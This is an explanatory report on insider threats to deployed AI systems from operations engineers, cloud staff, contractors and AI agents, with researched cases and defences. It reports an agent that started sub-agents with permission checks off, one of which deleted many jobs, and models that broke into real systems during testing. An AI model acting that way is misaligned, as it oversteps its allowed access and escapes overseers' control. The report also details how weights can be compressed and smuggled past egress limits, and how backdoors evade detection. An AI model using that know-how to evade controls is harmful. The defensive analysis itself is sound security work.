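# Maintenance and support staff as a security risk to deployed AI systems

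## Who services a deployed AI system and what they can reach

An AI system in daily use needs people to look after it. Engineers restart its servers and install updates, technicians replace failed parts, and support agents look into customers' complaints. Contractors grade the system's answers so that the developer can improve them, and outside specialists test it for weaknesses. All of them need some access to do their jobs. Servicing access is access that an organization gives someone to run, repair, support, test or label data for a system. An insider is someone who misuses servicing access.

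Insiders are an old problem in computer security because most defences exist to keep strangers out, and an insider is already past them. In an AI system, an insider with the right access might also copy the model, alter how it behaves towards everyone who uses it, or pass their access on to somebody else. What each person could do depends on which parts of the system their job gives them access to.

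Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. It has published several versions of its security policy, and people have publicly disputed what the policy means. Other systems probably have the same parts, perhaps under different names.

### One request through the system

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent for bookkeeping, and an employee asks it to find an unpaid invoice and email the client a reminder.

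A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are stored in large files. Anyone who copies these files can run the model on their own machines without the owner's safeguards. In *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, its 2025 announcement of stricter safeguards (AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3), Anthropic described secure computing environments for the weights that limit how much data can leave.

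Files in storage answer nothing by themselves. An inference server is a machine that holds the weights in memory and answers users' requests. A busy service runs a great many of these machines, so many copies of the weights exist at once, and some of the machines belong to other companies. Claude is available in many regions through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, and more recently of Microsoft. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, inferred from this in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Claude's weights sit in a large number of those companies' ordinary data centres. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.)

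When the employee's request reaches one of these servers, software there puts the system prompt in front of it, and the model processes both together. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions added to every request, for example that the agent works for this firm, may send email, and must not change bank details. Someone who can edit it can change the agent's behaviour for every user immediately, without access to the weights.

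A safety classifier, usually a separate model, screens the request and later the answer. Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards described classifiers that do this to block a narrow range of harmful information. Staff can switch a classifier off for chosen traffic, sometimes for good reason, but they can also forget that they did. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarized the company's own account of one such case, in which the classifiers that block biological weapons content were off for all human-feedback contractors for eleven months. The same setting also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged.

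To find the invoice, the model writes a structured request, such as a search of the accounting system, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. That software needs agent credentials, the keys and tokens that let an AI agent act in other systems. They are usually kept outside the model, in a settings file or a secrets store. Someone who obtains them can open the accounts or send the email directly, bypassing both the model and the classifier.

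A deployed AI system logs each request, the answer and each use of a tool. Engineers use these logs to find faults, and security staff use them to find misuse. Logs often contain users' own words, so people with access to them can often read customers' conversations. ai.rud.is reported that Anthropic is moving towards keeping 30 days of data from its most capable models, partly because it caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

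Not all logged activity is reviewed, though. Anthropic's automated monitors check all extended-reasoning output from common agent software inside the company. They sample 0.2% of a large class of other internal traffic that involves tools, and roughly 0.02% of the rest.

### Who does the servicing

Each servicing job gives access to some of these parts. The entries below describe the access each job commonly allows without special precautions, because companies divide the work differently and good safeguards remove much of that access.

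| Role | Can read | Can change | Can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations engineer, who keeps the inference servers running | Settings, system prompts, logs, sometimes the memory of a running server | The model version in use, the system prompt, classifier settings | Weights, if the job includes loading or moving them; agent credentials on the servers |
| Cloud operator, who works for the company that rents out the machines | The state of machines and networks; customers' data only if the design leaves a route to it | Which machine runs which job, network routes, the software underneath the customer's own | Weights in memory or on disk, if the design lets staff into a customer's machine |
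| Data-centre technician | Very little through a login | Hardware and cabling | Whatever is readable on a part that leaves the building; possibly data from a machine in use |
| Support agent | Account details, often conversations | Account settings, login resets, usage limits | Conversations and customer records |
| Labelling contractor | Answers from models, including some unreleased ones | The ratings that later training uses | Answers, and any access key that the work platform exposes |
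| Outside tester | Answers from models with some safeguards off | The test environment and its network connections | Answers and test results; weights only if the developer hands them over |
| AI operations agent | Whatever its credentials open, often code, logs and settings | Code, running jobs, settings | Anything within reach of its credentials |

Support agents, labelling contractors and most outside testers have no normal route to the weights, but they can still hold something valuable. Labelling contractors are probably the largest group of all. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had about 50,000, vetted only by the vendors that supplied them. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that a few such contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key (a code that lets software send requests to a model) and used models outside their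 assigned work.

Outside testers often need a model with its safeguards off, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described how Claude models broke into real systems on three occasions during testing. Their cyber safeguards were off for the tests, and a configuration mistake in a third party's test environment had left them connected to the internet. The tester's network therefore needs protection, as do the tester's passwords. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a report that unauthorized users had accessed Mythos, an Anthropic model on restricted release, with the credentials of a worker at a contractor that evaluates the company's models.

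The last row of the table covers AI agents because developers now give them the work of staff and the access that goes with it. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it used Claude Opus 4.6 in model training, security and deployment safeguards, both with and without human operators.

This access can spread further than anyone intended. In a case ai.rud.is summarized from the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring any of the agents, so it discovered the deletion from the damage. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to check. It has since added controls that would very likely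 have prevented the bypass.

### Counting reach and authorization separately

Anyone protecting a system needs numbers for each of these roles. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose a format for these numbers in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. The guide covers models that developers use inside their own companies, but the method also applies to deployed systems.

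A developer first sorts access by type. Some people can only send requests to a model, some can fine-tune it (adjust its weights by further training), and some can access the weights themselves. Delaney and colleagues include the weights of retired models, which may still be highly capable and are easy to leave off a list. The developer then estimates how many employees and contractors have each level of access, and separately counts the people who can use versions with reduced safety filters. The guide recommends giving this part to regulators in confidence, because a detailed description of insider defences would help a malicious insider.

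A count of the people with permission to use the weights omits a technician who can open an inference server's cabinet but has no such permission. It also omits an engineer who can log in to restart the server but cannot open the weight files. A useful inventory therefore counts, for each group, both the people who can reach a machine that holds the weights and the people authorized to use them.

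An inventory of who can reach the model weights is easier to build from the places that hold them than from the staff list. These places may include the main store, backups, inference servers at each site, and copies that someone made for a test. For each place, the inventory lists who can log in, who can change the software that runs there, and who can physically touch the machine. It also lists people who can get temporary access on request, even if they have not asked this year. Names are more useful than totals at this stage because one person may appear under several headings. Automated accounts and AI agents need their own entries.

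An invented example shows how far the two numbers can drift apart. A developer runs its model on machines that it rents from one cloud provider:

| Group | Can reach a machine that holds the weights | Authorized to use the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineers who load and move the weights | 60 | 60 |
| Developer's other operations staff, including those who can request a temporary login | 90 | 0 |
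| Cloud provider's operators | 40 | 0 |
| Data-centre technicians | 150 | 0 |
| Total | 340 | 60 |

A manager who asks how many people have access to the weights could be told 60 or 340, and both answers would be honest, because the larger count includes 280 people who can reach the machines but may not be able to copy the weights. A technician, for example, may be able to handle a server all day and get only encrypted data. For each group, somebody should be able to name the control that prevents people who can reach the machine from taking a copy. If nobody can, it seems prudent to count that group as able to copy the weights.

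A similar inventory for the system prompt, the classifier settings and the agent credentials would give different totals, quite possibly larger ones. An inventory that covers only the developer's employees would omit the cloud provider's 190 people in this example and any contractors whose names only a vendor knows.

### Who counts as an insider

These two ways of counting underlie a public dispute about Anthropic's promises. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic committed to being highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal the weights of models under the ASL-3 standard. The policy defined a basic insider as someone with no persistent or time-limited access to "systems that process model weights", and a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access or can request time-limited access. Anthropic promised robust controls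 against basic insiders but left sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones (people who act for a government) out of scope.

"Sophisticated" is slightly misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. Most support agents and labelling contractors are basic insiders, however skilled they are. An operations engineer who can log in to an inference server is a sophisticated insider from the first day at work. The definition leaves unclear how to classify the cloud provider's operators and technicians, who have access to the same machines but work for another company.

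In November 2025, just after Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably in breach of its own policy, which committed it to protecting against corporate espionage teams. He pointed out that copies of Claude's weights run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which have an interest in competing AI models. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a team to take the weights, he argued, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

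The conclusion fails if the partners' staff count as insiders, because then the policy excludes those with access to the machines. Habryka thought this was a big stretch of the word. He reported that the five to fifteen people he had asked, many with some background in security, took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors. He also pointed out that if the executives of partner companies are sophisticated insiders, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the heads of competing firms and still comply with its policy.

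The policy's wording gives him some support. A footnote to the words "internal employees" defines the two classes, and a separate clause covers models in a partner's environment. In the changelog entry for the May 2025 version, which is still in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justified the exclusion by citing the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft.

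Habryka estimated that, on the broad reading, the policy leaves out roughly 2,000 to 3,000 people, at least 20 times the 50 to 100 that he and the others he asked had expected. He did not think the choice especially reckless, and he saw about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year. He objected that Anthropic had promised something specific and seemed not to be doing it.

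Two Anthropic staff members replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including cloud partners, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders answered the concerns in the post.

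Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, considered Habryka's scenario out of scope. He thought it natural to group everyone with authorized access together, whoever employs them, and cited guidance from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, as closer to his reading. He reasoned that such people are hard to defend against for similar reasons, and that a company has its own reasons to limit their number and vet them. He doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners. At the capability level in question, he worried mainly about lone terrorists and small groups, and he did not think the scenario added much to that risk.

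Karnofsky also disputed the numbers, though neither he nor Habryka gave a headcount. He thought that Anthropic's own people would outnumber the outsiders who met the definition, and he doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights. Habryka agreed that almost nobody there was authorized, but argued that a security policy exists to stop people from doing what they are not authorized to do, and that the footnote was about access to systems that process the weights.

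Karnofsky then conceded part of this, which narrows the dispute considerably. He had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorized access to the weights, and even after asking around he did not know why the policy was worded differently. If the term covers anyone with access to the machines, the policy leaves out many people at other companies. Karnofsky's reading leaves out few of them, but it requires Anthropic to be able to stop a cloud provider's technician who can physically reach a server. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he said he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

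Habryka doubted it. Another commenter objected that physical access to a server does not give someone access to its contents, and that Amazon designs its machines so that even its most privileged staff cannot access customers' data. Habryka replied that attackers with unrestricted access to hardware have a long record of getting past such protections. This part of the disagreement is about engineering, so defining "insider" will not resolve it.

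Karnofsky had said he would press for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, no longer contains the definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders, and no replacement settles the position of a cloud provider's staff. Anthropic explains in that version that it found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid and now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk from its systems.

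The term "insider" sometimes includes AI systems. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, including "AI systems themselves". Delaney and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires signatories to guard against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by models. In their own guide, they treat misbehaving AI as a separate category and limit insiders to employees and contractors with privileged access. A comparison of two companies' insider programmes should probably start by checking which meaning each company uses.

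Version 3.4 also sets a much more demanding standard for when AI can automate research in key fields. Under it, even insiders with the highest level of access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the controls would have to apply to all employees and contractors, including the chief executive. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following it alone.

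ai.rud.is reported that in the August 2026 Risk Report Anthropic still placed sophisticated insiders outside what its ASL-3 protections cover, and added that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against them. Anthropic's reasons for the exclusion appear to have changed. In May 2025 it argued that the risks from its models did not warrant protection against such insiders. In the February 2026 Risk Report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, it wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The protections are still meant to stop corporate espionage, so Habryka's question about the cloud partners applies to the August report as much as it did to the 2025 policy.

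## Copying model weights

An engineer who can log in to an inference server may be able to leave with a copy of the model. This depends largely on how readable the weights are inside the machine and how quickly data can be moved out of the building.

A company can encrypt weight files in storage and in transit between data centres. But the server must decrypt them to run the model, so it does this at startup and keeps the decrypted weights in memory for as long as it answers requests. On ordinary hardware, someone with full control of the machine can read the weights from memory.

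Maintenance increases the risk of theft because it involves so much legitimate copying. Staff load the weights onto new servers when demand grows, send them to other regions, and replace them everywhere when a new version comes out. A thief's copy looks much like one of these transfers, at least until it leaves the company's systems. Copying also leaves the original in place, so nobody finds anything missing.

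Stolen weights are valuable because the thief pays to run the model but not to train it. The research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, but RAND thought the weights themselves might reveal it.

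The defender's main advantage is the size of the weights. An engineer can memorize an architecture, as RAND pointed out, but the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. RAND expected them to grow, and reasoned that their size makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time. The reasoning behind it requires no assumptions about the attacker. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre over its network, nobody has taken more than 10 gigabytes that way.

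Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them over a connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes about 4.4 hours, so an engineer could finish within one night shift. If the connection is capped at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, copying takes about 185 days, or about 46 days if the thief can first compress the weights to a quarter of their size.

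The cap on outbound data only delays an attacker, so someone has to look for the theft in the meantime. Anthropic, which introduced egress limits in May 2025, pairs them with monitoring that can block traffic when the volume looks unusual. It called the controls preliminary and gave no figure for the rate. It expected eventually to set the limits so low that taking the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems. It also reported that building the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems.

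This safeguard is attractive against insiders because it applies regardless of who is sending the data or what permissions they have. But it is easy to misconfigure so that it protects much less than the headline number suggests.

A cap on each server is much weaker than a cap on the whole site. If 200 servers may each send 1 megabit per second, someone who controls all of them can send 200 megabits per second, and the copying time falls from 185 days to about 22 hours.

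The cap also has to let customers' answers through. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, about 240,000 bits. At that rate, a cap of 1 megabit per second has room for about 360,000 users. If each user also receives one image and half an hour of speech a day, the cap has room for about 360. A text service with 100 million daily users would send out 24 trillion bits (3 terabytes) a day, more than the whole 2-terabyte model. A cap on total traffic can't protect the weights of a service that size unless the developer first shrinks the legitimate traffic.

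*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that text generally compresses far better than weights, so a developer can compress the answers and set a stricter cap on outgoing data without cutting off users. It also suggests a layered design in which the most capable model sends only a few bits at a time to a weaker one, which writes the full reply. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model physically separate from those that send finished speech and images to users. Only the language model's own output would then have to cross the boundary with the stricter cap.

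Another approach is to check that every message leaving an inference server matches an incoming request, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends. (Exfiltration means moving data out of the place where it is meant to stay.) An engineer on the server could then no longer send data out just by opening a connection. They would need someone outside to send requests, or a customer account of their own, so the paper also recommends identity checks on users. For staff with privileged access, it recommends strong identity checks and a way to revoke access quickly.

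The cap on outbound data is probably the weak point where servicing staff are concerned. Someone has to be able to raise it, because the company sometimes needs to send 2 terabytes to a new data centre and cannot wait half a year. An operations engineer who can change the network settings, or add a destination to the list of exceptions, could send the weights out quickly and without much skill. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do in 2025. It would make sense to require the same approval for changing the cap as for reading the weights.

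In its 2025 report, Anthropic requires cloud partners to have equivalent security controls and names nine kinds, including audit logs, insider threat protections and approval for access. Egress limits are not on the list, though it may be incomplete and a partner may well have them. Anyone assessing a system that runs in several companies' data centres should ask about each site separately.

### What compression does to the arithmetic

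The fourfold compression in the example is ordinary. Developers often shrink their own models two- to fourfold by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes the models cheaper to run. They stop there because the model must still run quickly and answer well. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a thief doesn't have to meet these requirements while compressing the model. The thief can damage it, then pay for retraining to repair it, and still spend far less than the original developer did.

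They tested this on small public models from the Qwen2 family, whose weights normally take 16 bits each, and scored the repaired models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns about 25%. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 56.5% before compression, 54.9% after being cut to 1.15 bits per weight and repaired, and 48.4% at 0.58 bits. The paper describes the 1.15-bit version as sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to fourteen.

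If a 2-terabyte model could shrink as much as the small model did at 1.15 bits, the transfer at 1 megabit per second would take about 13 days instead of 185.

That condition is uncertain, because the result for a larger model was much worse. A version with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, and recovered only to 65.5% at 3 bits, where an existing compression method did just as well. Brown and colleagues gave this model only a twentieth of the retraining, so the comparison may be unfair. They also think that large models may be easier to compress, and suggest a 160-fold reduction for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights. They based that figure on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and did not run full tests of whether the model still worked.

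The saving also depends on how compressed the weights already are. If a developer serves its model at 4 bits per weight, a thief who compresses the weights to 1.15 bits each shrinks them by a factor of only about 3.5.

Brown and colleagues then estimated how long a theft would take from a service roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. Their attacker already controls a server and can read the decrypted weights, but the company inspects all outgoing traffic. The attacker therefore has to hide the stolen data inside ordinary answers to accounts they control. The paper assumes up to 200,000 such accounts, room for stolen data in up to a tenth of the output, and a 0.1% chance each day that the company notices. The upper ends of those ranges give these results:

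| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed: time needed, chance of finishing unnoticed | Compressed 32-fold: time needed, chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days, 0.2% | 188 days, 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days, 89% | 3.7 days, over 99% |
| Text, one image and half an hour of speech | 6 days, 99% | 4.5 hours, over 99% |

The right-hand column is pessimistic for the defender. Compressing the weights 32-fold leaves half a bit per weight, a little below the level at which the small test model had already lost eight points. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's own machines, which somebody might notice, and it assumes that a heavy flow of stolen data is no easier to notice than a light one.

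In the table, adding one image a day to the text speeds up the theft about fiftyfold, more than compression does. Raising the company's daily chance of noticing the theft from 0.1% to 1% cuts the thief's chance of success in the compressed text-only case from 83% to about 15%.

The scenario fits a foreign intelligence service better than it fits a member of the operations staff. One engineer is unlikely to run 200,000 accounts, and with 2,000 the compressed text-only theft would take about 51 years. But the engineer may not need the accounts if they can raise the cap or switch off the inspection. Brown and colleagues also explicitly exclude a physical insider who could copy the weights to a USB drive. Egress limits don't prevent that kind of theft, so the paper's numbers don't measure the risk of it.

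### What is publicly known about weight theft

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have become public since. The nearest recent insider case at a major developer involves a charge of intercepting, or trying to intercept, conversations rather than stealing weights. The US Department of Justice announced the arrest of the accused, an OpenAI employee, in October 2026 (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026).

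In 2024, RAND counted one definite leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the best available at the time and whose copies could not be recovered. It relied on news reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

The Mistral case is more useful here because the company explained what happened. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that an anonymous user posted files named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, on or about 28 January. A link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day, and people who tried the model found it came close to GPT-4 on at least one test. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote that the source was "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He described the files as a compressed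 and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers.

Mistral itself had therefore supplied the weights. The employee's company was entitled to have them, but the employee was not entitled to publish them. This was a leak, which is what RAND was counting. Bengio and colleagues mention both theft and leakage as dangers, but their statement about the record covers only theft. The two accounts therefore appear to agree, though this is an inference, since Bengio and colleagues do not discuss the Mistral case. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of someone taking weights by breaking into a developer's systems or abusing a job there, but at least one person who received weights legitimately has published them.

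The distinction matters less than it might seem for someone protecting a system, because the leak was still a misuse of access that somebody had granted. An egress limit around Mistral's own servers could not have stopped it, because the copy was already on a customer's machines. A limit at the customer's end would not have helped much either unless it was very tight. Such limits protect the largest models, but this one was small and compressed. If it had 70 billion weights, as its name suggests, it would fill 35 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Sending that takes about 47 minutes at 100 megabits per second, and even a 1-megabit cap would only stretch it to about three days.

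The lack of confirmed thefts is only moderately reassuring. The Mistral leak became known because the leaker published the files. A competitor or government that took a copy would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and the owner might never notice the theft or might choose not to disclose it. Bengio and colleagues also report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and note that some developers have made no public security commitments.

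### Restricting where the weights can go

Most of the other safeguards against copying try to keep the weights in a few known places. Anthropic's 2025 report lists restricted storage locations among its controls. If software enforces such a rule, it prevents a researcher from leaving a forgotten copy on a test machine without egress limits or monitoring. It doesn't protect the copies in approved locations, which operations staff work with every day.

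A stricter version limits what people can do with the weights inside the approved location. RAND observed that although people use weights constantly, most uses don't require reading the whole file. Someone who tests a model needs it to answer questions, and someone who restarts a server needs it to load. A developer can give both of them an interface that runs the model but doesn't let them copy the weights. Then only people who load and move the files or maintain the interface should be able to take a copy. This is probably the most effective safeguard in this section against copying by ordinary staff, but it has to cover every route to the machine, including the administrator login people use when the interface breaks.

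Anthropic authorizes the devices that staff use to connect and allows only listed programs to run on them. These controls help when an outsider tries an engineer's stolen password from an unknown computer or tricks the engineer into installing a malicious program. Anthropic claims only that the program list, together with its monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". A dishonest engineer already has an approved laptop and doesn't need malware, because the programs that the job requires usually include one that copies files.

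### Tracing a copy after it leaves

A watermark in model weights is a hidden pattern that identifies a particular copy. It does not prevent copying, but if the copy turns up later, the owner can prove where it came from. If each site has a different watermark, the owner can also tell which site lost it.

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that change the weights themselves, and preferred the watermark. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Constantly rearranging the weights was meant to stop pieces stolen at different times from fitting together, but the rearrangement was at least partly reversible. The watermark took a tenth of a second to compute on one processor and could record the time and the data centre or server. They could still read it without errors after retraining the model on 1.2 million tokens.

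That is a light test. In the same paper, Brown and colleagues used a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as in the watermark test, to repair their compressed 1.5-billion-weight model. A thief who followed that approach would therefore alter the weights far more than the watermark test did. They also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. For now, it seems fair to expect a watermark to identify a careless leaker, but it is less certain to identify a careful one.

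The Mistral leak does not settle how well watermarking works in practice. Mensch said that the leaked files carried a watermark and that a customer's employee was responsible, but VentureBeat does not say whether the watermark identified the employee. It did not deter the employee, who may not have known about it. The files were still online when VentureBeat published its article, and Mensch had apparently left a comment on the page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

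A watermark also helps only if the owner obtains a copy of the stolen weights, which never happens if a competitor runs the model privately. When a copy does surface, a mark of the kind Brown and colleagues tested identifies a server and a time. If forty people could log in to that server on that day, the owner still needs a trustworthy record of who did.

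## Changing a running model or its agents

Egress limits don't stop someone from altering a model in place. An engineer can rewrite one line of a system prompt without sending any data out, and the change can reach every user within minutes. How long the change lasts depends on how obvious its effects are and whether anyone compares the running system with the version the company approved.

### What someone with servicing access could alter

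A new line in the system prompt could make the bookkeeping agent from the earlier example favour one supplier, avoid a subject or repeat a slogan. This is usually the easiest change to notice, because the prompt is short and in plain language, so anyone who reads it can see the addition. Users often notice the change in behaviour too, unless the instruction applies only in rare situations.

Changes to safety settings are less visible because most customers never ask for anything that a classifier would block. If somebody switches the classifier off, those customers get the same answers as before. Mostly, only people who wanted the blocked answers see a difference, and they have little reason to complain. This is consistent with the eleven months when Anthropic's contractors worked without the biological weapons classifiers.

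A change to an agent's tools can cause harm even when the model behaves correctly. For example, a bookkeeping agent may find the invoice and draft a correct reminder, but if someone has altered the software that carries out its requests, the client may receive a reminder with a different bank account on it. A reviewer who reads only the conversation would find nothing wrong. New credentials can be even harder to notice. If someone replaces the agent's key with one that also opens the payroll system, the change has no effect until a request leads the agent to that system.

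Tampered fine-tuning data takes effect only when the developer next trains the model, which may be weeks later and after the person responsible has left. It can make the model less careful in general or create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a request contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

Changing the weights directly can have the same effects without waiting for a training run, and nobody can spot the changes by reading through billions of weights. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme for several years to detect such backdoors. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that backdoors stay dormant in normal testing. Statistical analysis of the weights worked best on small models and much less well on large ones. Working backwards to find the trigger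 was more successful but needed a lot of computation. They consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, partly because there are too many possible inputs to search.

All of this assumes that the defender can examine only the suspect model. A defender who also has a trustworthy copy can compare the two and detect a single altered weight as easily as a rewritten prompt.

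### Two changes to Grok's system prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has acknowledged two unauthorized changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, both in 2025.

In February, X users found that the prompt told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quoted Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, who explained that an employee had made the change believing it would help, without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. xAI reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. The change was short-lived, though neither Babuschkin nor Nolan said exactly how long it lasted.

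Babuschkin was glad that xAI kept its prompts open, and thought the system was working as it should. The open prompts did expose the change, but one employee had still been able to give the model a political instruction that applied to every user. Babuschkin's explanation was that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. A technical block on unreviewed changes would have stopped the employee regardless of culture.

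The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to the xAI statement that VentureBeat reprinted. Grok's reply bot on X began inserting claims of "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about business software. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this went on for several hours. xAI reversed the change and published an explanation late the next day. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025) attributed the change to an employee, but xAI gave no name. Grok also generated replies blaming a "rogue employee", but this is weak evidence because the bot may have been repeating what people were posting.

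By May xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but the company admitted that somebody had circumvented it and did not explain how. That makes the May incident more worrying than the February one. If an employee can still write directly to the live prompt, the process covers only the changes that people choose to submit for review.

xAI promised extra checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Publication helps only if the servers run the published text. Outsiders can't verify that, so the company has to compare the two automatically, and xAI's statement did not mention doing so.

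Both changes were blatant, and members of the public noticed them quickly. An instruction to recommend one company's products slightly more often could well have lasted for months.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accuses a former intern, Tian Keyu, of sabotaging a research team's training runs in 2024. The models were still in training, not running in a live service, but the case involves shared storage and code, which operations staff also work with.

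According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleged that Tian tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. The company dismissed him in August and sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. Fortune (2024) reported that posts on Chinese social media put the damage at up to $10 million. ByteDance called such figures greatly exaggerated and said that its official projects were unaffected.

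The people involved disagree widely about how long the interference lasted. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (Yang, 2026) summarizes the account Tian gave in an October 2026 podcast. He admitted using a program to stop or stall another intern's jobs about five times in roughly ten days. He said that the intern had been stopping other people's jobs and that managers had done nothing. He rejected the word "poisoning" and apologized to the company, which he said had cut off his access soon after finding out.

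Five former colleagues replied under their own names on the day of the broadcast. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) describes their account, in which the sabotage began in March 2024 with altered weights in a text encoder, a model that turns written descriptions into numbers for an image generator. They allege that it later spread to a larger video project, where tampered code disrupted training while the logs showed normal values. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) treats all this as one side's account and gives 30 July as the day they caught him.

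Tian had not responded to the technical claims by mid-October. Reporters for iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the online profiles of three signatories and found that two were joint first authors on the video project. This is stronger evidence of the signatories' identities than of their technical claims.

Discovery therefore took about ten days, up to two months, or four and a half months, depending on whose account is right. The longest figure is plausible because large training runs often fail for innocent reasons, and the colleagues say these failures looked like hardware trouble.

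A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report based on the ruling. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

### Reviewing and signing a release

A company can manage everything that shapes the model's behaviour the way it manages its software. It keeps system prompts, classifier settings, tool definitions and training scripts in a version-control system, which records every version and who made each change. One person proposes a change, another reviews and approves it, and an automated process puts it live. Staff cannot edit the live version directly.

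A reviewer can read a new line in a prompt but not a new set of weights, so a review of weights has to cover the developer's training code, data sources and test results.

Approval is useful only if the servers run what the reviewer approved, and a cryptographic hash provides a way to check. A hash is a short value that software calculates from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a hash usually written as 64 characters, whether the file holds a one-line prompt or 2 terabytes of weights. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one.

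A list of approved hashes doesn't help if the person who swaps a file can also edit the list, so the company digitally signs the list with a private key. Every server holds the matching public key and uses it to verify the signature. The people who can write to the weight store should not be able to use the private key.

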